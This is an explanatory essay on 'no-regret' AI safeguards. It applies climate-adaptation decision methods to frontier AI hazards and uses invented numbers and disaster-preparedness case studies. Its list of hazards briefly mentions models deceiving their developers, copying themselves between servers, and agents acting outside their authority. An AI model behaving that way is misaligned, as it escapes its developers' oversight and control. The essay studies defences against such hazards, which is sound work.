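# No-regret AI safeguards: protections that pay off whichever dangerous capability emerges

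## What does it mean to call an AI safeguard "no-regret"?

A no-regret AI safeguard is a protection against severe harm from AI whose benefits at least equal its costs in every future considered, including one in which the harm never becomes possible. The term comes from climate policy, where planners must choose the width of a drain or the height of a sea wall decades before anyone knows how much the climate will change. AI developers and governments have a related problem. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a dangerous capability can emerge before they are ready. Nobody can say beforehand which capability it will be.

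The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A developer trains one by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

A hazard is a way in which an AI capability could cause severe harm. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve AI developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The hazards that recur most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out or makes easier, and the automation of AI research. Some companies also include models that copy themselves from server to server and earn money for their own upkeep, large-scale manipulation of the public, or models that deceive their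 developers. Meta's policy covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation, automated research and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend).

In these policies, also called safety frameworks, developers commit to protecting their models and, in most cases, to testing them and strengthening the protections if the results are bad. Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, measured by testing, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology when it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what 2021 tools would have given them. OpenAI commits not to deploy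 such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

A compute threshold is a cruder trigger. Legal duties apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, whatever the model can do. The threshold is attractive because a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, but can test for a capability only once the model is at least partly trained.

### The timing problem

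Tying a safeguard to a test result works well if the safeguard is quick to build. But every safeguard has a lead time, the time from the decision to build it until it works. Suppose a developer finds that its new model crosses the threshold for cyberattack, and that the protection the model needs will take eighteen months to build. Because the developer didn't start earlier, it must either hold the model back for that long or release it without the protection. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared contain conditions for halting deployment, but holding a model back is expensive, especially if competitors don't do the same.

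Starting earlier means starting without the test result, and that result is hard to predict. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) explains that more computation and data lower a model's average prediction error in a fairly regular way, but the particular abilities that result are hard to predict and can seem to appear suddenly. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao expected the problems to resist AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25%. A compute threshold can therefore identify a model that is likely to be unusually capable, but not which abilities it will have.

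Kolt and colleagues also argue that delay is often the worse mistake, because harm that spreads through connected systems can multiply over time, while the burden of an extra guardrail often only adds up. They claim this only for certain cases, and I think the argument is less conclusive than it seems.

It is an argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to spend money on securing model weights, screening questions about biology or watching for AI agents that exceed their authority. Money spent on the wrong safeguard provides little protection, even if it is spent early.

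In *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, the infrastructure economists Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces relate to one another, how likely the outcomes are, or how much they matter. AI hazards involve all three kinds of uncertainty.

### The climate planners' list

The French economist Stéphane Hallegatte, who has worked on the climate version of this problem for years, points out in *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change* (2010) that designing a building for the climate of Córdoba is no harder than designing one for that of Paris, but designing one that can cope with both is hard. He sketches two futures for Paris, one with the present climate of Bordeaux and one with that of Córdoba, and shows how the city could regret either doing too little or doing too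 much. If it only installs air conditioning for vulnerable people and the heat of Córdoba arrives, it ends up with air conditioning everywhere and large retrofitting bills. If it changes its buildings and streets early and gets only the climate of Bordeaux, it has spent money on protection it hardly needed.

Hallegatte's way out was to stop optimising for one forecast. The article *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) lists five kinds of strategy, most of which Hallegatte and colleagues later illustrated with cases:

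1. No-regret strategies bring benefits even if the climate does not change. Repairing leaks in water pipes is almost always a good investment, whatever the rainfall.
2. Reversible and flexible strategies keep down the cost of being wrong. A city that refuses to let people build on land that may flood can change its mind almost overnight if the land proves safe. Once the houses are up, it must choose between retreat and protection, and both are difficult and expensive.
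3. Safety margins are cheap extra capacity. Water managers in Copenhagen plan drains for 70% more runoff than at present, because a larger drain costs little at the design stage and a great deal to add later.
4. Institutional or "soft" measures take the place of concrete. Hallegatte gives early warning, evacuation and insurance as alternatives to sea walls and dikes.
5. Shorter planning horizons reduce how far ahead anyone has to guess. Where an area may become prone to flooding, a builder can put up cheaper houses with a short life instead of houses meant to last a century.

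Only one of Hallegatte's five strategies is called no-regret. The other four can all involve some loss: the city forgoes profitable building, the large drain may never fill, and the cheap house wears out. Hallegatte still recommends them because the loss is small or the planner can undo it.

Whether a measure is no-regret also depends on its location and scale. Hallegatte and colleagues count sea walls as no-regret in many coastal cities because storm surges at today's sea level already justify the expense, even though Hallegatte's soft measures are meant to replace sea walls. The two positions are compatible because the no-regret case covers only a wall high enough for today's storms. An extra metre pays off only if the sea rises far enough to need it.

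The analogy with AI is weaker here. Floods already happen, so a flood planner can weigh the price of a wall against current losses. A safeguard against an AI hazard that has not yet appeared prevents no current losses. It can pay for itself only through co-benefits, which are gains it brings even if no hazard appears, such as protecting trade secrets.

### Four meanings of one phrase

*Designing Climate Change Adaptation Policies* (Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis, 2011) uses "no regret" in a strict sense, only for measures that their co-benefits alone justify. By that standard, an AI safeguard is no-regret if its benefits at least equal its costs in every future considered, including one without the hazard. Whether a safeguard qualifies therefore depends on which futures are considered, and it may no longer qualify if someone adds another. Usage was never uniform, even in climate policy.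 *Degrees of Change*, a report on climate warming and Canada, describes no-regret options as those that reduce risks from current climate conditions, which a measure can do even if its benefits don't cover its costs.

A low-regret safeguard may lose something in some futures, but the loss is small compared with what it saves in others. Copenhagen's drains are a good example. A safeguard can therefore be low-regret even if the hazard never comes, as long as the loss was modest.

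A robust safeguard performs acceptably across many futures. Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues illustrate robustness by comparing several plans for controlling floods and irrigating farms in an imaginary river basin. A single medium-sized dam scores best if the future resembles the past, but does serious damage if rainfall is heavier. Two smaller dams with some forest management are a robust choice because they score positively in all four scenarios considered. But if the future does resemble the past, a planner who chose the two smaller dams would have done better with the single one.

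In decision theory, regret is the difference between the payoff of a choice in a given future and the payoff of the best choice for that future. A "no-regret" safeguard only has to be better than doing nothing, so it can still leave regret in this sense if a better option was available.

Finally, an option-preserving safeguard keeps open a later choice that would otherwise close. For example, a government may buy land it has no present use for so that private developers cannot build there before it decides what to do with it. Taken by itself, the purchase loses money. Preserving an option differs slightly from being reversible, which means that the planner can undo the measure itself.

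In AI policy, the meaning of "no-regret" has tended to drift towards robustness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a forum at the United States Capitol in September 2025, where about eighty participants from government, industry and research discussed "no-regrets" actions. The term meant steps that improve preparedness without requiring confident predictions about AI timelines or outcomes. One policy option from the event, a government-wide coordination hub for advanced AI risk, might well be useful whichever hazard arises, but it could still waste money if none does.

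The phrase therefore combines three separate claims: that a measure helps against several hazards, that it is cheap, and that it is worth having even if no hazard appears. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, as two familiar safeguards show. Weight security protects a model's weights against theft or unauthorised copying. A biological-misuse classifier scans users' questions and a model's answers for signs of work on biological weapons, and blocks what it flags.

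| Meaning | Weight security | Biological-misuse classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Plausible for basic protection, which also guards trade secrets; doubtful for protection against the most capable states | Fails: without a biological hazard, the costs remain and almost nothing comes back |
| Low-regret | Depends on how much protection the developer buys | Passes if it is cheap to run and seldom blocks legitimate biologists |
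| Robust | Passes for hazards that begin with stolen weights | Fails: it does little about cyberattacks or an agent acting outside its authority |
| Option-preserving | Passes: a developer cannot recall a stolen copy | Passes for biology only: the developer can tighten or relax the screening as evidence comes in |

The entries for weight security depend on the level of protection. Eleven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include weight security, and developers commit to resisting more sophisticated thieves as their models become more dangerous. Each increase in protection needs its own justification. Ordinary access controls may pay for themselves by protecting a company's secrets, but that doesn't show that defenses against a foreign intelligence service would do the same. Weight security also does little to stop a customer from misusing the model through the developer's own service,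 since that doesn't require stealing the weights.

The classifier fails the strict test but could still be well worth building. Hallegatte, Lecocq and de Perthuis compare preparing for very large climate impacts to insuring a house against fire. People buy fire insurance even though a fire is unlikely, because the loss would be so hard to bear, but nobody calls the premium no-regret. A developer that built only no-regret safeguards would reject most of the protections aimed at a single catastrophic hazard.

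Whether a safeguard is no-regret also depends on whose costs and benefits count. The developer pays for weight security, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so a safeguard can be worth its cost to society but not to the company that has to build it. Even measures that pay for themselves may not get built. Hallegatte found that Mumbai had neglected many no-regret options for protecting against floods, and suggested imperfect capital markets, a lack of political will and fragmented institutions as possible reasons.

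The remaining questions are which AI safeguards qualify, at what level of protection and under which of the four meanings, and what a regulator may infer from the answer. If a safeguard leaves the developer better off in every future, a legal duty to build it may add little, unless obstacles like Mumbai's keep the developer from building it. If it leaves only society better off, or does so only in futures where a particular hazard appears, the case for a duty must rest on how large and likely the harm is and how long the safeguard would take to build once the danger was clear.

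## How can a safeguard be valued before anyone knows which hazard will emerge?

To value a safeguard before anyone knows which hazard will emerge, a planner must first list the possible futures and estimate what each safeguard would gain or lose in each one. This is laborious but uncontroversial. People disagree about how to use these estimates to choose a safeguard, and in particular about whether the planner needs to say how likely each future is.

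The following example illustrates the disagreement with invented numbers. Suppose that at most one of three hazards will appear: help with biological weapons, cyberattack, or an AI agent acting outside its authority. Any of them would cause a loss of 100 if nobody had prepared. A general safeguard, meaning one that reduces harm from several hazards without being rebuilt for each, costs 20 and reduces the loss by 30 whichever hazard appears. A hazard-specific safeguard costs 12 and reduces the loss by 50, but only if its own hazard appears. The table shows each choice's net gain over doing nothing, which is the harm it avoids minus its cost.

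| Choice | No hazard | Biological | Cyber | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General safeguard | −20 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Biological safeguard only | −12 | +38 | −12 | −12 |
| All three specific safeguards | −36 | +14 | +14 | +14 |

### Expected value

The standard method is to give each possible future a probability, multiply each option's net gain in that future by the probability, and add up the results for each option. The planner then chooses the option with the highest total.

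Suppose there is a 90% chance that one of the three hazards appears, and each is equally likely. The general safeguard then nets an expected 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7. The three specific safeguards together save 50 whichever hazard appears and cost 36, so they net 0.9 × 50 − 36 = 9. One specific safeguard has only a 30% chance of meeting its hazard, and nets 3. The planner should therefore build all three specific safeguards, though they are only slightly better than the general one.

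With six possible hazards, the general safeguard becomes the better choice. It still nets 7, while covering all six with specific safeguards costs 72 and nets minus 27. Each additional hazard adds 12 to the cost of full specific coverage but doesn't make it more likely that a hazard will appear.

This result relies on the hazards being equally likely. A specific safeguard is worthwhile whenever the chance of its hazard exceeds 24% (12 divided by 50). If forecasters gave biology 60 of the 90 percentage points, a biological safeguard alone would net 18, more than twice as much as the general one, regardless of how many other hazards shared the remaining 30.

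People disagree about whether anyone can supply such probabilities. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson replies to critics who consider the risk of extinction from AI too speculative to justify regulation. He thinks people can at least estimate the probabilities. He breaks the risk into three parts: developers build a system more capable than people, its aims diverge from theirs, and a more capable species displaces a less capable one. He argues that each part has some precedent, so a forecaster can estimate the probability of each and multiply them.

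But even if this works, it gives only a single probability for a single catastrophe. A planner choosing between safeguards needs to know how that probability divides among biology, cyber and agents. That depends on which abilities the next models will have, and Kolt and colleagues explain that these are hard to predict.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule for making decisions without probabilities. For each possible future, the planner works out every choice's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best choice in that future. The planner then picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

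In the example, the best choice is to build nothing if no hazard appears, and otherwise to build the matching specific safeguard, for a net gain of 38.

| Choice | Regret if no hazard appears | Regret if a hazard appears | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| General safeguard | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| One specific safeguard | 12 | 0 if it matches, 50 if not | 50 |
| All three specific safeguards | 36 | 24 | 36 |

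The general safeguard now ranks first because it is never very far from the best choice, although it isn't the best in any of the four futures.

Climate economists do the same calculation on a larger scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) covers 100 possible states of the world. A schedule of emission cuts has zero regret in the state for which it is optimal and positive regret in the others. The most robust schedule is the one with the lowest maximum regret across all 100 states, and choosing schedules this way leads to faster cuts.

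It isn't obvious what a unit of regret is worth in practice. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, offers one interpretation. If a policymaker had to compensate people for the gap between the policy they got and the best one they could have had, the largest regret would be the most the policymaker might have to pay.

If the general safeguard has a co-benefit of 20, perhaps because it also protects trade secrets, it breaks even when no hazard appears and gains 30 when one does, so it is no-regret in the strict sense. Its largest regret is still 8, because a developer facing the biological hazard would have gained 38 with the biological safeguard. The strict label can also depend on a difference too small to matter in practice. With a co-benefit of 19, the safeguard would lose 1 if no hazard appeared and would no longer qualify.

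Lawyers writing about AI tend to use a different rule that also needs no probabilities. Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly uses the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat.

In the example, maximin and minimax regret lead to different choices. Counting both harm and cost, the worst outcome is a loss of 100 for doing nothing, 90 for the general safeguard and 86 for all three specific ones, so a maximin planner builds all three. A single specific safeguard is worse than doing nothing by this rule, with a worst-case loss of 112, because the planner may pay for it and then suffer a different hazard in full. Tokson's argument that maximin justifies regulation when it reduces a meaningful catastrophic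 risk therefore works for measures that cover every hazard on the list, but not for a measure that covers only one.

Minimax regret also has an awkward property: the ranking of two choices can depend on what else is available. Suppose the planner may also combine the general safeguard with any one specific safeguard, and that their savings add up to 80. If the hazard matches, the combination nets 48. Because regret is measured against the best available result, the general safeguard's largest regret rises from 28 to 38. The largest regret from adopting all three specific safeguards together remains 36, so the planner switches to them, although neither option has changed. The planner still rejects the new combination because its largest regret is 50.

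Savage himself came to distrust minimax rules. In the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he counts them among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics and argues that careful study leads almost unavoidably to personal probabilities (Savage, 1972). His objection matters here because a planner who uses minimax regret must still decide which futures to include in the table, and any future included can determine the choice, however unlikely it is.

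### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making (RDM) in response to this difficulty. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with "predict-then-act" analysis, in which experts agree on a forecast and then look for the best policy under it. No policy is chosen if the experts can't agree, and the policy they choose may fail if their forecast is wrong.

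RDM works in the opposite order, starting with a plan, often the current one. The people responsible for the plan set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure of. Analysts then run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and use statistics to find what the failures have in common. Finally, the planners look for changes that would prevent those failures and decide whether the changes are worth their cost. They may repeat the cycle several times.

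One of RAND's case studies is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a Southern California water agency whose 2005 plan ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 scenarios. It failed in 120 of them, meaning its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. Six quantities were uncertain, but high costs came only from a combination of three: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain soaking into the aquifers, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.

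The agency could therefore watch for that combination instead of arguing about the climate in general. RAND tried a version of the plan in which the agency made the same early investments, but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years and took corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. The number of failures fell from 120 to about 30, and to 25 with some extra recycling and water storage.

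The agency learned which conditions make the plan fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Failure in 120 of 200 cases doesn't mean a 60% chance of failure, because nobody has claimed that the cases are equally likely.

RAND's other case concerns federal terrorism insurance, which Congress had to renew or let lapse in 2007. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had concluded that the programme would cost taxpayers money, on the assumption that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that assumption, along with 16 others, and found that the programme saved money under almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the programme, and RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate.

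The worked example is small enough to analyze this way by hand. Suppose the chance that some hazard appears is left unspecified, the hazards are equally likely, and general and specific safeguards can't be combined. With two hazards, the general safeguard is never the best choice by expected value. With three, it is best if the chance of a hazard is between 67% and 80%. Below that range it is best to build nothing, and above it to build all three specific safeguards. With four or more hazards, the general safeguard is best whenever the chance exceeds 67%.

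Two planners who put the chance at 75% and 95% would disagree about what to build if the list had three hazards, but not if it had five. With five, they have no practical reason to settle their disagreement about the forecast, and would do better to check whether five is the right number.

### The value of waiting

The calculations so far assume the planner builds now or never. Often the planner can also wait to see which hazard appears.

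In a classic analysis from environmental economics, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) consider whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is permanent, while preservation leaves the choice open until people know more about what the land is worth. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning more will therefore undervalue preservation, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action, and points out that spending can be irreversible too. A fishing fleet, for instance, is hard to convert to another use. A safeguard designed for one hazard may be similarly hard to adapt to another.

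In the example, a planner who waits pays 12 for one specific safeguard, and only if its hazard appears. If the safeguard worked immediately, waiting would net 0.9 × (50 − 12), or about 34, far more than any choice made in advance. But some of the harm will occur while the safeguard is being built. If half of it does, the safeguard saves 25 rather than 50, and waiting nets about 12. Waiting and building the general safeguard break even when about 60% of the harm occurs before the specific safeguard is ready. That percentage is the same whether there are three possible hazards or thirty, because the planner only ever builds one specific safeguard.

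Whether to wait then depends on how long the safeguard takes to build. Suppose the harm would spread evenly over two years. A safeguard that takes six months to build would come too late for a quarter of the harm, and waiting would net about 23. If it takes eighteen months, it would come too late for three quarters, and waiting would net less than 1. Warning time matters just as much, because even a slow safeguard may be ready in time if tests reveal a dangerous ability a year before anyone misuses it.

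Co-benefits greatly lower the break-even point. If the general safeguard has its co-benefit of 20, it nets 27, and waiting is better only if less than 16% of the harm comes before the specific safeguard is ready.

The value of learning isn't the same as the net advantage of delay, so it is easy to overstate the case for waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates the two. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that one waits. The option value used in investment theory, associated with the economists Dixit and Pindyck, is the net value of waiting. In the example with three hazards and half the harm falling early, learning which safeguard to build is worth about 12 to a planner who has waited. But waiting gains less than 3 compared with building all three at the start, because the delay loses half the protection.

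Irreversibility is a reason both to delay building an AI safeguard and to build it early. Waiting avoids spending money on a single-purpose safeguard that can't be recovered if the hazard never appears, while building early can prevent harm that can't be undone. Kolt and colleagues give the example of lockdowns, which work best before an infection has spread, when officials know least about it.

Climate policy has the same conflict, and economists have tried to measure it. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that waiting can be right if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of rapid tipping favour early action. It reports that studies using realistic climate figures typically find that the irreversibility of emissions is the stronger consideration. That result doesn't automatically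 apply to AI, because it depends on how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. A similar analysis for AI would need to estimate, for each hazard, how quickly harm follows capability.

When a safeguard has to be developed through research, the developer must also decide when to do that research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that must choose when to pause for a fixed period of safety research. Pausing later may make the research more productive, because the models are stronger, and leaves less further development that could make the results obsolete. But the developer then runs its earlier models with less protection. Waiting can be better only if stronger models do make the research more productive and the results of earlier research would have become less useful. Even then, the hazard in the meantime may outweigh the gain. If research is equally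 productive throughout and its results stay valid, the developer should do the research first.

A developer can also start work on a safeguard and decide later whether to finish it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm in the model can run a limited pilot, which teaches it things about its own organisation that it wouldn't learn by waiting, and then deploy fully or drop the idea. A developer could do the same with safeguards, building a prototype for each hazard and finishing only the one it needs. This would shorten the lead time at a fraction of the cost of building every safeguard in full. But according to the paper, a staged decision is a true option only if, among other things, the possible loss is bounded. A developer that delays a safeguard against a catastrophe may not meet this condition, though a company that delays buying software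 easily does.

### What the example leaves out

The example allows only one hazard to appear, but a single very capable model could bring several at once. If each hazard keeps its 30% chance and the savings add up across hazards, a tendency for hazards to arrive together changes the regrets but not the expected values. In a future where all three hazards appear, the three specific safeguards together net 114, while the general one nets 70. The general safeguard's largest regret rises to 44, above the 36 for all three specific safeguards, so the ranking by largest regret reverses.

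The possibility of hazards that nobody has listed favors the general safeguard. If the chance of a hazard stays at 90% but one hazard in twenty is unlisted, the three specific safeguards together net slightly less than the general one. If one in three is unlisted, they make a net loss of 6. This is probably the best argument for general safeguards, but it relies on the most generous assumption in the example, that the general safeguard saves 30 against *any* hazard, even though its designers can't have tested it against a hazard they hadn't thought of.

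The example also treats general and specific safeguards as alternatives, but a general safeguard may be most useful for giving people time to build a specific one. Suppose three quarters of the harm would occur before a specific safeguard was ready. Waiting to build the specific safeguard nets less than 1, and building only the general one nets 7. Now suppose the general safeguard also slows the harm, so that only a quarter of it occurs before then. Building the general safeguard now and the specific one when needed nets about 30, if their savings add. The same pair would net only about 7 if the general safeguard didn't slow the harm. A planner who counted only the harm that the general safeguard prevents directly would miss most of its value.

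### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

No published study appears to have tested a set of AI safeguards across many simulated futures, as RAND did for the water agency.

The most explicit proposal comes from Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends RDM as an alternative to contested forecasts and criticises developers' policies for treating each category of hazard separately. Developers have no agreed response, for example, to a cyberattack that disables a laboratory's biosafety procedures. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans for specified scenarios in a registry run by a public authority, which would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

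Mengesha calls the proposal tentative. The registry would give analysts the lists of scenarios and responses that RDM needs at the outset, but not the model that links them. RDM also needs that model, though some of its numbers can be uncertain. The water agency had one because engineers understand fairly well how rain becomes groundwater. Nobody has a comparable model of how, say, a stricter access rule changes the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

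Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, develop an economic model in which a regulator and a firm, such as an AI company, learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator and may not bear all the harm it causes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The result also holds if slower scaling gives society time to develop protections.

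This result is precise, but it doesn't help a planner choose between safeguards. The technology in the model is either beneficial or harmful, with no distinction between biological and cyber hazards. The guarantee concerns the worst outcome rather than the largest regret. A regulator who accepted the theorem would still need estimates of the harms and benefits to set the cap.

RAND's work on AI strategy has mostly taken forms other than robust decision making (RDM). *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six archetypal strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps". A step that suits all six strategies isn't necessarily no-regret, though, because it may not pay off in every future a planner could face. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to RDM by using four scenarios to explore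 how different levels of cost from AI risks would affect the net benefits of AI.

Crisis exercises explore futures with people instead of a computer model. Girven describes 52 two-hour sessions, each based on one of nine scenarios about artificial general intelligence, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. The aim is to find out which decisions and capabilities a government might need. Unlike a computer model, these exercises can reveal an option that no analyst had listed. But the players face one future at a time, and the sessions don't produce the estimates of costs and savings that the methods above require.

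Existing AI rules contain one element of a robust plan, a provision for changing course. Kolt and colleagues compare four prominent frameworks, from the United States, China and the European Union, and find that all of them can be revised. None specifies what kind of information should lead to a revision. Kolt and colleagues don't consider this necessarily a defect, since rules written to cover every contingency also have limits. Still, the water agency's plan improved because of a scheduled check and a threshold fixed in advance, and a general power to amend the rules provides neither.

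## Has preparing for unknown hazards paid off outside AI?

The worked example assumed that a general safeguard saves as much against an unexpected hazard as against the ones its designers had in mind. Emergency planners have made similar assumptions for decades, and some of their preparations have since been tested by hazards that nobody had planned for. The results are mixed, and the evidence that preparations were useful in several kinds of emergency is much stronger than the evidence that they were worth their cost.

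### What disasters have in common

All-hazards planning means preparing for emergencies in general instead of for each kind separately. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency worked this way long before the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, federal money and attention moved towards terrorism. Two members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, how much preparing for a terrorist attack differs from preparing for a flood or a chemical spill.

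The Department of Homeland Security had already drawn up a list that made the comparison possible. It began with 15 scenarios, 12 of them terrorist attacks, worked out the tasks that each would require, and grouped the critical ones into 36 capabilities that police, fire, medical and public health services should have between them. GAO, in *Homeland Security* (2005), went through the department's descriptions and found that 30 of the 36 applied to every kind of emergency. These include search and rescue, evacuation, public warnings and triage. Only six were specific to terrorism:

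- detecting chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials
- investigating terrorists and intervening to stop them
- collecting information and recognising threats
- sharing information between agencies
- combining and analysing intelligence
- protecting critical infrastructure against attack

All of these except infrastructure protection are ways to prevent an attack. GAO points out that even infrastructure protection overlaps with ordinary safety work, because shatterproof glass protects people from a storm as well as a bomb.

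All 21 capabilities for responding to an emergency apply to every hazard, while none of the five for prevention do. Good intelligence can prevent a terrorist attack but not a hurricane. The work after the damage is done is much the same for both. One expert told GAO that managing the Pentagon site on 11 September had combined familiar routines for handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

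GAO counted descriptions of capabilities and did not test how well anyone performed them. The count gives managing volunteers the same weight as fighting fires, and dividing up the work differently would have produced a different fraction. Homeland Security officials estimated that about 80% of tasks would be necessary in any scenario, but this comes from the same planning exercise, so it isn't independent confirmation. The interviews are slightly stronger evidence. Of 54 local departments that answered a question about response, 37 said that responding to terrorism was very similar to responding to other disasters, or more similar than different. However, GAO did not choose the departments at random and warns against generalising from them.

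### Money for one threat

Over four years the department awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments, mainly to prepare for terrorist attacks. Local officials told GAO that the emphasis on terrorism was too heavy. They tried to buy equipment and training they could also use in the emergencies they regularly faced, which the grant rules allowed as long as the purchase served counterterrorism too.

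Less than three weeks after GAO released its report, Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) suggested that the complaints GAO had collected might have predicted the department's response to the disaster. The complaints show that local services wanted different priorities, but not which capabilities were missing on the Gulf Coast or how much more a differently divided budget would have achieved.

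It is unknown how much of the $11.3 billion was still useful when the disaster was a hurricane. A radio that connects police and fire crews is as useful in a flood as after a bombing, but a radiation detector is much less useful in a flood. GAO found that it was hard to tell what the grants had achieved even for their main purpose, because there were no common standards for responders' performance. The absence of another large attack would not prove that the money was wasted, since some of it may have helped prevent one.

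### Britain's influenza plan

In November 2011 the British Department of Health published a pandemic strategy that was still the country's only one when Covid-19 arrived. The department wrote it for influenza but meant it to be adaptable to other respiratory diseases, an approach officials described as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

Influenza was a reasonable place to start. Hallett (2024) accepts in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, that it was the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen. She lists eleven major epidemics and pandemics since 1889, at least five of them influenza. Only one of the six that began after 1980 was influenza, but three of the others (SARS, MERS and Ebola) had caused only 12 UK cases between them.

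Covid-19 came from a coronavirus, and the government abandoned the strategy instead of adapting it. Hallett concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The chapter on strategy in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes a more basic problem than the choice of virus. The planners assumed that a new virus would almost certainly spread through the country whatever the government did. In their worst case, half the population would have symptoms and 2.5% of those people would die, or about 837,500 people based on the UK's 2020 population. The plan was mostly about coping with deaths on this scale. It did not consider how to suppress the virus, or when a lockdown might be justified.

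This would have been a serious gap in a severe influenza pandemic too. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the doctrine was a much bigger error than the choice of virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he is not a neutral witness, but its contents support his claim.

Some of the missing measures already existed elsewhere in the health service. The programme for "high consequence" infectious diseases routinely tested people, traced their contacts and isolated them. Nobody had prepared to do this on the scale of a pandemic, because officials planned for the two kinds of outbreak separately, and Covid-19 fitted neither plan. Contact tracing is a general safeguard because it works against many infections, but it is of little help in a pandemic if there is only enough capacity for a small outbreak.

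The UK Covid-19 Inquiry cites an estimate that the pandemic will cost the government more than £376 billion. Whether spending on preparedness is worthwhile depends on how much of the cost better preparation would have avoided, which can't be determined from the total. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, therefore goes too far in treating the pandemic's enormous cost as proof that such spending is worthwhile. Her more cautious statement, that some of the financial and human cost may have been avoidable, is easier to defend.

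There is clearer evidence that buying late was expensive. The national stockpile of protective equipment was too small, so governments across the UK had to buy more while the rest of the world was doing the same. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026), they bought about £15 billion worth and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Some overbuying is understandable when nobody knows how long an emergency will last. The earlier calculation of the value of waiting assumed that a safeguard would cost the same in an emergency as beforehand, which was untrue of masks and gowns in 2020.

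### Vaccines for a virus nobody had seen

Vaccine researchers had prepared for an unknown virus more successfully. A vaccine platform is a reusable method of making vaccines for different diseases. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions for making part of a virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. To target another virus, developers change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process.

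Developing and rolling out a national vaccine ordinarily takes 10 to 20 years, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 4 report*, a summary of the Inquiry's vaccine findings by barristers at Garden Court North Chambers. For Covid-19 it took less than a year from the first UK case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* cites a study estimating that by March 2023 the vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives among people aged 25 or older in England, and over 25,000 lives in Scotland.

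Researchers conceived many of the mRNA vaccines as cancer treatments, so part of this research could have been worth funding even if no pandemic had come. This brings vaccine platforms closer to being no-regret in the strict sense than anything in the American grants or the British influenza plan.

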